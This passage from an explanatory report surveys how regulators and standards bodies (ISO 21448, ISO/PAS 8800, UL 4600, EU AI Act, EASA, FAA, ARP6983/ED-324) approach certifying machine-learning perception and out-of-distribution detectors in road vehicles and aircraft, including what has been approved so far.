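A certifier could also assess the whole vehicle's behavior without setting a performance requirement for the OOD detector. If an independent lidar system brakes for any solid object in the lane, the safety case could rely on that system and treat the OOD detector as an optional extra. The vehicle could then fail for braking too weakly after a correct warning, but no longer because the detector missed a camel behind a fence.

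This approach puts the requirement where the danger is and doesn't require proving a miss rate for the monitor, which nobody can do. It seems to be the best available approach for vehicles with enough independent equipment. However, the lidar system must now meet the full requirement, including for rare failures, and a false alarm that causes hard braking in traffic is also a failure of the vehicle.

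Hodge and colleagues note that most OOD research examines the effect on the learned component, not how errors spread through the rest of the system. A safety case for the whole vehicle needs evidence of this spread. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the aviation regulators EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also do not reduce the assurance they demand of a learned component merely because it belongs to a larger system.

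### Rules for road vehicles and machinery

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that road vehicles can pose even when nothing in them is broken. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A camel on the road may begin as an unknown hazardous scenario. Developers look for such scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving, reduce the danger from those they find, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They continue this work after release by monitoring vehicles in the field.

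ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles. It covers training data, the argument for safety and measures during operation. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. Developers choose indicators of whether the case's assumptions still hold, and track those indicators during operation. None of these standards sets a maximum miss rate for unfamiliar objects, so developers have to propose and defend a target.

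The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess. Its requirements for such systems include risk management, suitable data, human oversight and robustness. These requirements apply to aircraft and road vehicles indirectly, through changes to each sector's own rules.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A camera system that stops a robot arm when a person approaches could be one. People could dispute whether the term covers a network that developers stopped training before sale.

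### Aviation rules still in draft

In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks for "learning assurance", meaning planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, applicants must test the network on independent data that reflect its operating conditions and show that it tolerates small disturbances and adverse situations. They must also provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its training data.

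Such bounds usually assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they can support a claim about new photographs of known aircraft, but not about an entirely new kind of object. For new kinds of object, the applicant has to rely on the limits of the ODD, on monitoring and on the rest of the system.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities could ask applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how the operator will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and the person needs a workable role with training, alerts and a way to take over.

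Aircraft developers assign each item an assurance level, from A for items whose failure could be catastrophic down to E for those with no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept applications with learned items at level A or B. This excludes the functions for which an undetected failure would be worst, and it fairly clearly implies that EASA considers current evidence insufficient for them.

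EASA's rules for AI were unfinished in autumn 2026. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to EASA, it sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that it was due in 2026.

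EASA also released a draft of its next guidance paper in June 2026. The draft adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, where the human user may be absent during operation (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August.

The FAA instead agrees requirements with individual applicants. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the properties it wants applicants to demonstrate, including the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour outside its ODD. The FAA wants to begin with networks that don't learn while in use, which reduces the problem of expiring evidence.

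A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, is preparing a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, later listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and supporting material on use cases as due in mid-2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

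They also report that the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process over the finished network. This matters for unfamiliar objects because a careful process can show that developers looked for gaps in their data, but only tests of the finished system show how it reacts to a kind of object they missed.

### What regulators have approved so far

The clearest approved argument for a learned aviation function concerns a small neural network that does not use images. Collins Aerospace built it to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company submitted the network's design and ODD, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA then approved a document that explains how such evidence can satisfy the existing rules.

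The argument depended on the task being modest. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and that algorithm presumably gives testers a reference answer for any input they choose. A detector that meets an unfamiliar object has no such reference, so the approval is little help in working out how to certify one.

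A closer case is the Swiss company Daedalean's camera system for detecting other aircraft. Daedalean applied for approval in December 2021, and its published roadmap scheduled certification at level C for 2023. In October 2025, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that the FAA and EASA were still reviewing the system and that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation.

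Product announcements can suggest more progress than there is. AVweb's *Universal Avionics Receives TSO Approval For Aperture* reported that the FAA had authorised a video system that its maker associates with machine learning and obstacle detection. The article says the initial version processes and displays video, so it does not establish that the FAA approved a learned obstacle detector.

Robotaxis with learned perception already carry passengers in US cities. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles under federal rules, so a federal regulator may not have examined how a robotaxi's detector handles unfamiliar objects.
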